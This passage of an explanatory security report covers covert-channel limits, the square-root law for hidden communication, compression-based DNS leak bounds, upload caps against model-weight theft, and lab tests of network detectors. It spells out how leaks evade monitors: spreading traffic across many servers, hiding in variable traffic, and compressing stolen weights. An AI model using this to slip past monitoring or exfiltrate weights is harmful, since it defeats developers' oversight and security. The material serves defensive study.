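A channel that the guideline accepts could leak a password in under three minutes. Even the "high" rate is too slow to steal weights through a single channel. But the limits apply to each channel separately, and the guideline was written for single computers. A thousand machines leaking 100 bits per second each could together leak a terabyte in about two and a half years.

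According to the guideline, slowing a covert channel often slows the system for legitimate users too, so designers have to balance performance against leakage.

### The square-root law

A limit in bits per second doesn't account for the risk of detection. An observer gathers more evidence of a steady leak every day, so a sender who wants to stay hidden has to use a smaller and smaller share of the traffic.

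Researchers first worked out these limits for steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary-looking file such as a photograph. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) summarised the finding that the amount a sender can hide safely grows with the square root of the space available, so four times the space holds only twice the message. If the sender fills a fixed share of the space, the chance that a good detector misses the message falls exponentially towards zero as the space grows. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law with four detection methods and a range of message and file sizes, and the results agreed closely with it.

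*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) proves that the number of packets a sender can hide grows with the square root of the traffic. It assumes that packets arrive independently at a known average rate, so random variation in the count can mask added packets. If an observer expects N packets, the actual count typically varies by about √N, or about 1,000 for a stream of a million. The sender can add about ε√(2N) packets while the observer's false positive rate and miss rate still sum to at least 1 − ε. Guessing gives a sum of 1. With ε at 0.1, the sender can add about 141 packets to a million, or 1,414 to 100 million.

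In the same model, an observer who counts packets and accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch 90% of attempts if each adds at least 4,400 packets to the million. Because attempts are rare, the provider with 10 million sessions needed a false positive rate of 9 in 10 million. At that rate, the observer can catch 90% of attempts if each adds at least 6,100 packets. Reducing false positives by a factor of 1,100 therefore raises the size of a detectable transfer by only about 40%, because independent random arrivals almost never produce a count that far above average. Real traffic produces such counts much more often.

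*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar law for radio signals hidden in background noise. A sender can pass on the order of √n bits undetected in n uses of the channel. As n grows, a sender who tries to pass more will either be detected or send something the receiver cannot reliably decode. The number of hidden bits per use therefore shrinks towards zero, although the total keeps growing.

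### Where real networks break the assumptions

The proofs are generous to both sides. Bash and colleagues let the observer know the statistics of the noise and how the sender constructs its signals. They also give the sender and receiver a shared secret, and Ker notes that in steganography this secret has to grow at least in proportion to the message. An agent that posts a log file to a public forum has no accomplice and no secret, and isn't hiding anything. The law says little about that case, and ordinary monitoring has a better chance there. (The proofs also treat an attempt and no attempt as equally likely, but Soltani and colleagues note that the sender's side of the result holds for other probabilities too.)

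*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who knows everything physically obtainable about the legitimate signal and subtracts it before looking for a hidden one. The amount of data that can be hidden from this observer still grows with the square root of n, and it is proportional to the variance of the noise left after the subtraction. By analogy, removing scheduled backups from a company's traffic counts before looking for anomalies should reduce the amount that can be hidden, but not change how that amount grows.

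Ahmadi and colleagues exclude cases where the observer is permanently unsure how large the remaining noise is, which is the situation most companies are in. Soltani and colleagues acknowledge that packet arrivals in many networks do not follow the simple random pattern. They extend the law to other patterns, but the gaps between packets must still be independent and the observer must still know their distribution. Nobody knows that distribution for an office where a new customer or a software update can change the traffic overnight.

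Suppose a company sends 500 gigabytes a day in packets of 1,000 bytes. If the packets arrived independently at a known rate, an extra 136 megabytes in one day would trigger the strict alarm 90% of the time. A thief who stayed below that would need more than 20 years to take a terabyte. But if daily traffic varies unpredictably by 10%, an extra 50 gigabytes looks like a busy day, and a thief could take the terabyte in 20 days. The amount a thief can hide then grows in proportion to the traffic rather than its square root.

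The law also fails if the sender can match the statistics of normal traffic exactly. The amount of data that can be hidden then again grows in proportion to the traffic, and *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) explains that no statistical test can reliably detect it. Ker questioned whether anyone could know those statistics exactly. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) thought perfect hiding unlikely in complex material such as digital media, because neither side fully knows the source. Text from a language model may be an exception, because the model can calculate the probability of each word.

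The square-root law does not hold for some channels, for more technical reasons. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extends the law to channels with a finite set of symbols, provided that no mixture of the other symbols looks like silence to the observer. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), an overview of the field, lists timing channels as a possible exception. *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) found that, in an idealised model of packet timing, the amount of data that can be hidden is proportional to the amount of traffic.

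A security team can't use these theorems to calculate how many bytes could be hidden in its own traffic without detection, because the answer depends on a model of normal traffic that the team doesn't have. The square-root limit is still a reason to combine evidence over long periods.

### A measured limit for domain lookups

Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, avoided the need for such a model. They studied domain lookups, which few sites block. The threat they considered was a compromised machine inside an organisation that communicates with an attacker's name server only through lookups. They accepted that a leak of one bit a day would be practically impossible to find, so they set out to flag every leak above a chosen size.

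Their method sets an upper limit on the information that a set of lookups could carry. For each machine and each registered domain, the software collects a day's lookups and compresses them with lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original. If the record shrinks to 3 kilobytes, the lookups cannot have carried more than about 3 kilobytes of information, whatever code the attacker used. This is because the attacker must be able to extract the stolen data from the lookups, and anyone can restore the lookups from the 3 kilobytes. Each compressor's result is a valid upper limit, so the software tries several and keeps the smallest result.

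A lookup can carry information in its name, type and timing, so the software measures each separately and adds the three figures. It flags any pair of machine and domain whose total exceeds 4,096 bytes in a day. That limit averages about 0.4 bits per second, within the range the 1985 guideline accepted. In test transfers of known size, the estimates were 5% to 11% too high.

Paxson and colleagues describe the procedure as free of false negatives, but for timing that depends on their assumption that network delays blur differences smaller than 10 milliseconds. They therefore measured time in 10-millisecond steps. In the measurements they relied on, a typical client's delay varied by 32 milliseconds over ten lookups, but for a quarter of clients it varied by less than 10. On those steadier connections, timing might carry somewhat more data than they estimated.

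The researchers ran the procedure on data from six sources, which they said contained 230 billion lookups in total. The rounded counts in their results add up to about 221 billion because the analysis left out some days. They set the limit at 4 kilobytes a day for the three sites where they could see individual machines, and at 10 kilobytes a day where the data mixed many machines together.

| Source | Days analysed | Daily limit | Domains flagged | Confirmed tunnels | Flagged in a typical week |
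|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research lab | 1,212 | 4 kB | 362 | 0 | 2.0 |
| National research lab | 2,565 | 4 kB | 433 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer centre | 1,642 | 4 kB | 38 | 0 | 0.15 |
| University campus | 45 | 10 kB | 371 | 0 | 32 |
| Chinese university networks | 5 | 10 kB | 67 | 0 | – |
| Feed dominated by a US internet provider | 53 | 10 kB | 5,256 | 57 | 358 |

Paxson and colleagues confirmed 59 tunnels, which are tools that carry other traffic inside lookups, and none was known to be used for theft. Staff at the national lab had set up two of them to get free internet access at WiFi hotspots. Of the 57 in the provider feed, 42 belonged to a company that helps people evade censorship, ten belonged to a free-WiFi product, and five had an unknown purpose.

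At the three sites with the 4-kilobyte limit, analysts would have investigated 833 domains over several years and found two tunnels, a precision of 0.24%. Four more domains were linked to malware, and Paxson and colleagues could not classify 41. That precision is very low for a classifier, but the three sites together would have had only about three domains to check each week, which would take less than an hour at 15 minutes per domain.

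The false alarm rate was also low. On one day at the industrial lab, the procedure narrowed 45 million lookups of about 65,000 domains to one domain for an analyst to review. The lab averaged about 0.3 flagged domains a day, so if that day's traffic was typical, the rate was roughly 1 in 200,000 domains per day. Axelsson's target was 1 in 100,000, although for a different unit of analysis.

Much of the reduction came from a list of domains that analysts had already checked and found harmless. Without it, the analyst would have had 12 domains to check that day instead of one. The guarantee of no misses covers only the measurement, so an analyst can still wrongly clear a domain, and the list then hides all its later traffic as well.

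### Trading leakage against work

Simpler measurements would have produced far more alerts. On one day at the national lab, machines made 76,523 lookups with names longer than 100 bytes, so name length alone was no use as a warning. Paxson and colleagues also tried a detector that raised an alert when all of a machine's lookups to a domain totaled more than 4,096 bytes. It produced 200 times as many alerts as their procedure, which would mean about 400 a week at the industrial lab. Counting each distinct name only once reduced this to five times as many as their procedure, but the detector could then miss messages sent by repeating names.

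Lowering the limit also gives analysts more domains to investigate. At the industrial lab, a limit of 256 bytes instead of 4,096 would have produced about 50 times as many, or roughly 100 a week. Paxson and colleagues found that the workload was roughly proportional to the limit raised to the power of −1.38. If that pattern held down to 20 bytes, which is strict enough for a password but well below anything they measured, analysts would have about 3,000 investigations a week.

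Four kilobytes a day is enough for about 200 such passwords, or a page or two of text. At that rate, one machine would need about 670,000 years to send a terabyte of weights to one domain. If all of the roughly 10,000 machines at the industrial lab sent just under the limit to the same domain, they would still need 67 years. But the limit applies separately to each pair of machine and domain, so it does not cap the total leaving the site. Paxson and colleagues acknowledged this gap and proposed measuring all of a machine's outside lookups together.

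The data from the national lab and the supercomputer centre lacked timing information, so only the industrial lab provided a test of the full procedure at 4 kilobytes a day. The data also predates AI agents. An agent that visits unfamiliar websites all day would probably give analysts new domains to review faster than office workers did in 2013, but these results don't show how much faster.

### Why a limit differs from an accuracy score

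Learned detectors often score very well in laboratory tests, but a detection rate is an average over the attacks in the test. If a detector catches 99% of them, the missed 1% may all be of one kind, and a thief who finds that kind can use it every time. By contrast, the procedure of Paxson and colleagues flags every transfer above its limit of 4 kilobytes a day, even if the method is new, as long as the data travels in the features that the procedure measures.

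This also helps when there are few real attempts to test on, because the detection rate above the threshold follows from how compression works. A team still has to measure false alarms, but can do that on its own ordinary traffic.

In return, the team can make no claim about transfers below the threshold, and it has to check every harmless transfer above it. Those checks were practical for lookups because lookups are short and repetitive, so a normal day's worth compresses to very little. Most other outbound traffic is less repetitive. An agent that pushes code to a repository or uploads a report sends new information every time, and a compressor cannot distinguish new code from stolen code. Paxson and colleagues cite earlier work on web requests that subtracted the fixed parts of the protocol and anything the machine had just received, leaving only what the user could have added. For an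 agent that writes thousands of lines a day, even that remainder is large. If the team cannot check the content, an upload could carry almost as much information as its compressed size, and the only firm limit is a cap on how much the agent may send.

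## Calculations comparing the size of model weights with upload limits

Greenblatt's *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits* compares the size of a model's weights with that of its legitimate output, which is mostly text and takes up little space. If the weights are larger than everything the servers need to send over the model's lifetime, a developer can cap total uploads at a level that customers never notice but that keeps the full weights from leaving over the network.

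### One terabyte at one gigabyte a day

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte. If the machines that store it can send out a total of one gigabyte a day, a thief who used the entire limit would need 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to copy the weights out.

Each time in the table is the file size divided by the daily allowance. The 6-terabyte size is based on *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, in which the security vendor Lucid Computing estimates that a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable has 6 trillion parameters. The 100-terabyte size comes from a projection Greenblatt made in 2024.

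| Total allowance per day | 1 TB file | 6 TB file | 100 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | 27 years | 164 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 16 years | 270 years |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 600 days | 27 years |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 60 days | 1,000 days |
| 1 TB | 1 day | 6 days | 100 days |

These times assume one allowance for the whole site. If each server has its own, a thief who controls many servers can take a different piece of the file from each. At one gigabyte per server per day, 100 servers could leak the terabyte in ten days, and 10,000 could leak it in 2.4 hours. The cap therefore has to apply to the cable that all the servers share. If several data centres hold copies of the same model, the developer also has to add their allowances together.

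The cap also has to be outside the intruder's control, since anyone who takes over a server can change any limit set in its software. Greenblatt proposed a building with a single entrance, several independent devices that count the bytes on the outgoing cable, and a cable that is physically unable to carry the weights out quickly. Guards would search people as they left, because someone could bypass the cap by carrying the weights out on a drive.

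### Why the base rate doesn't matter to a cap

A daily upload cap of one gigabyte holds back everything beyond the first gigabyte, whether the sender is a thief, a tricked agent or a backup program. Unlike a detector, it doesn't rely on telling attempts apart from other traffic, so the limit stays the same however rare attempts are.

The cap also works if nobody notices the attempt. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends limits enforced in hardware on the grounds that they prevent weight theft "even if attempts go undetected". A developer can test the cap in an afternoon by trying to send too much data through it, whereas testing a detector for rare events can take millions of harmless sessions.

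Legitimate transfers above the upload cap still have to wait or go another way. But the developer can measure this disruption in advance from its own traffic, without knowing anything about potential thieves.

The guarantee covers only the bytes that the cap counts, but information can also leave in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. Greenblatt thought a developer could keep such side channels negligible, but had not tested this and did not claim to be a security expert.

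### What monitoring still has to do

A cap delays a theft without ending it, so somebody has to find the leak before the last piece of the file leaves. The delay makes this much easier. If a monitor has the same independent chance q of noticing the leak each day, the thief's chance of finishing a T-day transfer is (1 − q)^T. To catch 95% of such leaks in time, the monitor needs the following daily chance of detection:

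| Time the cap buys | Daily chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% |
| 10 days | 26% |
| 100 days | 3% |
| 1,000 days | 0.3% |

A monitor that checks one site's traffic once a day might detect a leak on 3% of the days when one is under way and raise a false alarm on 1% of other days. Its results for single days are barely better than chance, but over a 100-day leak it has a 95% chance of raising at least one true alarm. In a year without a leak, it raises about four false alarms. Even if a leak occurs only once a century, so that nearly every alarm is false, a team can investigate four alarms a year thoroughly.

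The weak point is the assumption that each day's chance of detection is independent. A method that gets past the monitor one day will probably get past it the next, and 1,000 days of monitoring with the same blind spot are no better than one. Using several monitors that rely on different evidence therefore helps more than running one monitor for longer.

Thiergart and colleagues call for several kinds of monitoring alongside the cap, including counting the bytes that cross the boundary, analyzing traffic patterns and checking for hidden data. Staff also need time to stop a leak after they find it. A week's investigation uses up most of the available time if the upload takes ten days, but very little if it takes 1,000. Monitoring also has to cover misuse that needs little bandwidth. Greenblatt pointed out that an intruder could run the model on the developer's own machines without removing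 the weights.

Customers may notice a fast theft before any monitor does. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post about upload limits, objected that if a thief used a provider's whole allowance, every customer request would fail, and somebody would surely notice within a day. That is probably right, but providers need spare capacity for busy hours, and a thief could use that instead. If the cap is twice the average traffic, a thief can use the spare half without displacing customer traffic.

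A cap can also make an inaccurate detector usable. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposed scanning outgoing text for passages to which a language model assigns low probability, but letting a fixed amount of flagged text through each day. At 100 megabytes a day, sending two terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days, so nobody would need to review the false alarms. If a provider sends a terabyte of text a day, the filter could wrongly flag one byte in 10,000 without exceeding the allowance. However, the allowance doesn't limit anything that the filter fails to flag.

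### Greenblatt's estimate for a future model

One gigabyte a day is far too little for a large public service. A page of 500 English words takes about 3 kilobytes, so a gigabyte holds roughly 330,000 pages, enough for 33,000 users to receive ten pages each. The scheme works for a public model only if the weights are large compared with the model's total output.

Greenblatt estimated how much text a model would produce from how developers divide their money between training and use. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a set of findings about efficient training, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Greenblatt guessed that a lab's best model would handle at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. If the model were used more than that, the developer would have done better to spend more on training a better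 one. Most of the tokens in use are ones the model reads, and these don't have to leave the data centre.

Greenblatt then estimated the figures for GPT-6, which in 2024 was two generations away:

1. GPT-4's weights take up about 1 terabyte after compression.
2. Each generation uses about 100 times as much computing power for training, which means about ten times as many parameters. GPT-5 would then take up 10 terabytes and GPT-6 would take up 100.
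3. As a deliberately huge amount of output, suppose GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. That comes to 800 trillion tokens.
4. If compression reduces the text to 0.1 bits per token, the total is 80 trillion bits, or 10 terabytes.

The model's lifetime output would then be a tenth the size of its weights, so a thief who controlled all of it could extract only a tenth of the weights.

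As a check, Greenblatt started from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 produced a tenth of those words, it would produce about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would produce 200 trillion tokens in the same period, a quarter of the figure for the books.

The result depends heavily on the fourth step. Without compression, a token takes about 2 bytes, so 800 trillion tokens would fill 1,600 terabytes, 16 times the size of the weights. The output and the weights would be the same size at exactly 1 bit per token. The ratio of output to parameters matters just as much, and Greenblatt called it the main source of uncertainty. At the top of the guessed range, a model would handle 2,000 tokens per parameter. If a tenth of those were output, there would be 200 output tokens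 per parameter instead of about eight. Cheaper models are also harder to protect with upload limits, because developers deliberately make them small and then use them heavily.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would be a useful defence, even without a strong guarantee.

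Only developers know how much text their models produce and how large the weights are, but more recent guesses lead to a similar ratio. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* scales up the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to estimate that OpenAI produces roughly 1 terabyte of text a day. It puts the weights of a frontier model at 1 terabyte, so an upload cap set at the daily output would delay theft of the weights by only a day. If the best model wrote a tenth of the text, as Greenblatt assumed for GPT-4, it would produce 18 terabytes in six months, or 18 times its own size. One reader estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day and the same range for the weights.

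### Compressing text so that the cap can be tighter

Greenblatt proposed shrinking the output by dividing the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model and is subject to the upload cap, while the outer one deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the developer could tolerate losing, which predicts each next token of the reply. The inner centre uses arithmetic coding to send only the information needed to correct the predictions, and the outer centre rebuilds the full reply. Tokens that the weaker model predicts confidently take almost no data to send.

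In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token this way. Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits per token, the figure in the GPT-6 estimate, was unlikely without further measures.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the idea on a large set of real chatbot conversations. Gzip, a standard compression program, reduced the conversations to 77% of their original size. Arithmetic coding with a small language model reduced them to 18%, and using versions of that model adapted to each conversation's topic reduced them to 9%, or around 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, Greenblatt's 8 billion books would take up about 150 terabytes, more than the 100 terabytes of weights.

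A provider can compress answers further if the customer doesn't need the exact words. When the model was asked to rewrite its answers to competition maths problems as briefly as possible before compression, they shrank to 3% to 4% of their original size, with little loss of accuracy.

Their most extreme method sends ten bits per answer. A small model attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and a large model outputs only the ten replies. On problems that the small model had failed and a larger one could solve, this corrected 7% to 72% of answers, depending on the test. But on the easier tests, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain on those tests came from the extra reasoning and not from the ten bits.

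*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post accompanying the paper, uses these results to estimate how long exfiltration would take. If a provider sends a terabyte of text a day and has a terabyte of weights, exfiltration would take one day without compression, about ten with exact compression and about 20 with brief rewriting. The ten-question method would raise this to 250 days if it worked every time, but the post describes it as not ready for production. Exact compression is also difficult in practice because both data centres must calculate identical probabilities, and tiny numerical differences between machines can make a reply impossible to decode.

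Developers can also reduce the amount of data leaving the data centre without compressing it. Greenblatt suggested keeping the model's reasoning and any rejected drafts inside the data centre. He also suggested giving researchers who use the model heavily a workplace next to the data centre, with a separate upload limit for that workplace.

### Compressing the weights

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, cutting the time for a theft from months to days.

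The lower figure has better support. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test after roughly 16-fold compression, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at about sevenfold compression, but Brown and colleagues put less work into restoring it. The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more is how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. The researchers did not fully test that model's abilities or test a frontier model.

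Their compression factors start from 16 bits per parameter. The one-terabyte file in the earlier example already uses 8 bits, so it would shrink by a factor of 8 to 50, to between 20 and 125 gigabytes. At one gigabyte a day, the theft would take 20 to 125 days instead of 1,000.

This could cancel what a provider gains by compressing its text. With a terabyte of traffic a day, compressing the text to a tenth of its size makes the theft take ten days. If the thief then shrinks the weights by a factor of 8, it takes 30 hours, and with a factor of 50 it takes about five. Rinberg and colleagues based their proposal on weights being harder to compress than text, though they acknowledged research on making weights more compressible. A thief who will accept a slightly worse model may be able to compress the weights at least as much as the provider can compress the text.

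A developer should therefore base its upload cap on the smallest copy of the model worth stealing. If that copy is 20 gigabytes, making exfiltration take 1,000 days requires a cap of 20 megabytes a day, or about 6,700 pages of uncompressed text. A closed research site might be able to operate under that cap, but a public service could not.

Brown and colleagues studied three ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, failed because the researchers found a way to undo the changes. The most promising method was a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. The label survived further training, though the researchers did not test it against deliberate removal. It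 can help trace a stolen model but does not prevent theft. The researchers also recommended upload limits and limits on transfers between a provider's own systems.

### Images, voice and video

Legitimate output is small only if it is text. Brown and colleagues estimated how much data a typical user would receive each day from services that also produce other media, then calculated how long it would take to steal a 3.6-terabyte model from a service with 100 million daily users. The times below use 32-fold compression and their highest assumptions, under which the thief can use 0.02% of all output.

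| Service | Data per user per day | Time for full file | Time for compressed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 30 MB | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

At the assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success on the text service is about 0.2% with the full file and 83% with the compressed one. The calculation uses the same daily chance however much data the thief moves, which probably makes the fastest thefts look safer for the thief than they would be.

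Separating the systems avoids much of this problem. A voice assistant's language model can send text over a capped internal link to another server, which turns it into speech. The cap on the valuable model then only has to allow for text, however much audio reaches the customer. Brown and colleagues recommended internal transfer limits for this purpose. Separation doesn't help when the valuable model generates the images or video itself, although *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* suggests that a weaker model could compress them.

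### Secrets that fit under any cap

An upload cap of one gigabyte a day allows 50 million 20-byte passwords through, and a cap 100 times lower would still allow 500,000. Small secrets need other protection, such as access controls, allowlists and content inspection.

Some weights are small too. A company can adapt a public model with a LoRA, an add-on file that contains only the company's changes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a typical LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes. At an average upload rate of one gigabyte a day, a 100-megabyte file could leave an office in 2.4 hours. The LoRA may be the only secret part of the model, in which case the full model's terabyte size doesn't protect it.

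### Which organisations use or recommend caps

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights introduced the field's scale of five security levels. According to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, they run from SL1, which resists attackers with few resources and little skill, to SL5, which resists expert nation-state attackers. Rinberg and colleagues cite the report as one source for limiting outgoing data. A more recent RAND list of controls for AI developers includes storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices and isolating that storage from outside access.

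The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic already limits bandwidth as part of its ASL-3 security, the protections for its more capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "egress bandwidth controls" first among ten measures. The company says these controls make attempts to take "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but the report's entry on these controls gives no figure for the limit. The other nine measures include requiring a second employee's approval for access to weights and central monitoring with automated anomaly detection.

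Anthropic designed the programme to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The programme excludes nation-states with new attack methods and insiders with lasting access to the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the next edition, the company still listed the bandwidth limits in August and said that no frontier developer could yet withstand the excluded attackers. It redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness.

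The most demanding recommendation comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers. It wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. In the group's draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

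The standard is mainly for a developer whose models do most of its AI research. Such a developer would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less from a very low cap than a public service would. Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and they require other controls where this is not the case. They have not yet set specific bandwidth thresholds, which the standard lists as an open question.

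## Laboratory tests of network detectors and how far their scores carry over

An upload cap doesn't protect a password or a short document, so defenders depend on a detector for those. Much of the published evidence about detectors comes from laboratory tests. Testers need traffic in which the attacks are labeled, and live traffic doesn't come with labels. Researchers therefore either simulate a network and attack it, or record real traffic and add their own attacks. They then run the detector on the resulting traffic and compare its alarms with the list of attacks.

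In a laboratory test, the false positive rate depends on the harmless traffic, and the detection rate depends mostly on the attacks. A good score can fail to carry over to a real network because the test's harmless traffic was easier to judge than the network's own, or because its attacks were unlike anything a real thief or agent would do.

### The simulated Air Force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large comparative tests of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first test. The laboratory considered recording traffic from a working network, but that would have exposed private information, and removing it would have meant examining every email, file transfer and browser session. Instead, the laboratory built an imitation of a small Air Force base, using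 software to simulate hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing copies of public websites and logging in to other machines.

Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of this traffic with the attacks labelled. They then ran the systems on two weeks of unlabelled traffic and sent back the alarms. The unlabelled traffic contained 120 attacks over ten working days and about 66,000 harmless network sessions a day, a base rate of about one attack in 5,500 sessions.

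Three of the systems were meant to detect every category of attack. The two precision columns in the table are calculated from the published figures, with each attack counted as one session.

| System | Attacks detected | False alarms a day | Precision in the test | Precision at one attack in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 75% | 2 | 82% | 2.4% |
| Second | 64% | 20 | 28% | 0.2% |
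| Third | 45% | 46 | 11% | 0.06% |

The best system used handwritten rules that its developers had tuned on the labelled weeks. It detected almost all attacks of familiar kinds but missed many of the new kinds. At ten false alarms a day, the leading systems detected between 63% and 93% of familiar attacks, depending on the category, but less than 25% of new ones in two of the four categories. All three systems in the table missed a new attack that exfiltrated simulated secret material through a covert channel in web traffic.

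*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports the second round, which had eight research groups, more new attacks and stealthier versions of old ones. With at most ten false alarms a day, the best system in each category detected an average of 72% of old attacks carried out openly and 19% of new attacks. Ten of the 58 attack types got past every system.

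The 1999 test also had a category for exfiltration, called "Data". The testers wrote a security policy listing files that had to stay on their host machines, and an attack counted as Data if it sent those files out. In some of these attacks, the user had permission to read the files and sent them out with an ordinary application, as an agent with access to customer records could.

The results depended on which machine held the files. The Solaris machine kept detailed audit logs, and one system that used them caught all six Data attacks there. Another system, which examined the machine's file system once a night, caught five of the six. On the Windows machine, with five such attacks, and the Linux machine, with four, no system caught more than 40%. Fifteen attacks is a small sample, but both successes came from records kept on the machine itself, which supports NIST's advice to combine network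 monitoring with host monitoring. (The nightly check could only find a theft after the files had gone.)

### What the simulation left out

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh called the DARPA evaluation the most comprehensive so far but criticised nearly every part of it. The most serious objection is that nobody had shown that the simulated traffic would trigger as many false alarms as real traffic does. Real networks carry malformed packets and sudden floods of messages from faulty software, and some of this traffic is hard to distinguish from an attack. McHugh found no sign in the published descriptions that the simulation included any such traffic.

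The simulated base also carried very little traffic. McHugh calculated average data rates of between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for four days of the 1998 training traffic, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. More traffic of the same kind brings proportionally more false alarms, so McHugh estimated that at megabit speeds the daily number might be ten to a hundred times higher. At a hundred times, the best system of 1998 would raise 200 false alarms a day, and with the same nine true alarms, its precision would fall from 82% to 4%.

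Lippmann and colleagues partly agree in Lincoln Laboratory's own account of the 1999 evaluation. They attribute the low number of false alarms to light, steady traffic and the three weeks participants had to tune their detectors. Only about 411 megabytes a day crossed the boundary of the simulated base, compared with perhaps hundreds of gigabytes a day at a company that serves an AI model to the public.

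McHugh also objected to the laboratory reporting its results in false alarms per day. Changing the time stamps so that the same traffic seemed to take longer would improve the score without improving the detector. McHugh traced the unit to research on software that picks out words in recorded speech, where a military customer had wanted to know how many alarms an operator could handle. Security teams have good reason to want to know this too, but they can use the figure only if the tester also states how much traffic the detector examined, so that they can scale it to their own networks.

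The testers used broadly similar numbers of attacks in each category, although scans were by far the most common kind in practice. An overall detection rate of 75% therefore partly reflects the mix the testers chose, and the rate for exfiltration alone could be very different. Most of the attacks were also aimed at a few machines. A participant who noticed this could have set a detector to ignore the rest of the base, which would have cut false alarms without making the detector any better, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

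Mell, Hu and colleagues at NIST and Lincoln Laboratory acknowledged in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the field had no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems.

### Unusual traffic and harmful traffic

Rules tuned on old attacks tend to miss new ones, so anomaly detection is one alternative. In one part of the 1998 test, an anomaly detector that used Solaris audit logs caught all 22 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of the machine, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. It monitored the behaviour of particular programs on one computer, which is much more regular than network traffic.

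*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) questioned whether anomaly detection suits networks at all. The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who proposed that someone breaking into a computer would use it in abnormal ways. Gates and Taylor argued that researchers had applied her idea to networks almost unchanged, and they listed nine assumptions that had come with it, several of which matter for exfiltration.

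Unusual network activity is not necessarily malicious. Gates and Taylor cite a study that sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. The harmless classes included very large transfers between two machines. Stealing model weights would also involve a very large transfer, so a detector that flags such transfers may well catch the theft, but it will also flag backups and dataset downloads.

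Researchers also tend to assume that everyone means the same thing by "malicious". Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing software, which a military site may forbid and a university may treat as normal. Similarly, one company may want its coding agents to publish to a public repository, while another forbids it. A detector trained on the first company's traffic would learn to accept what the second wants to stop.

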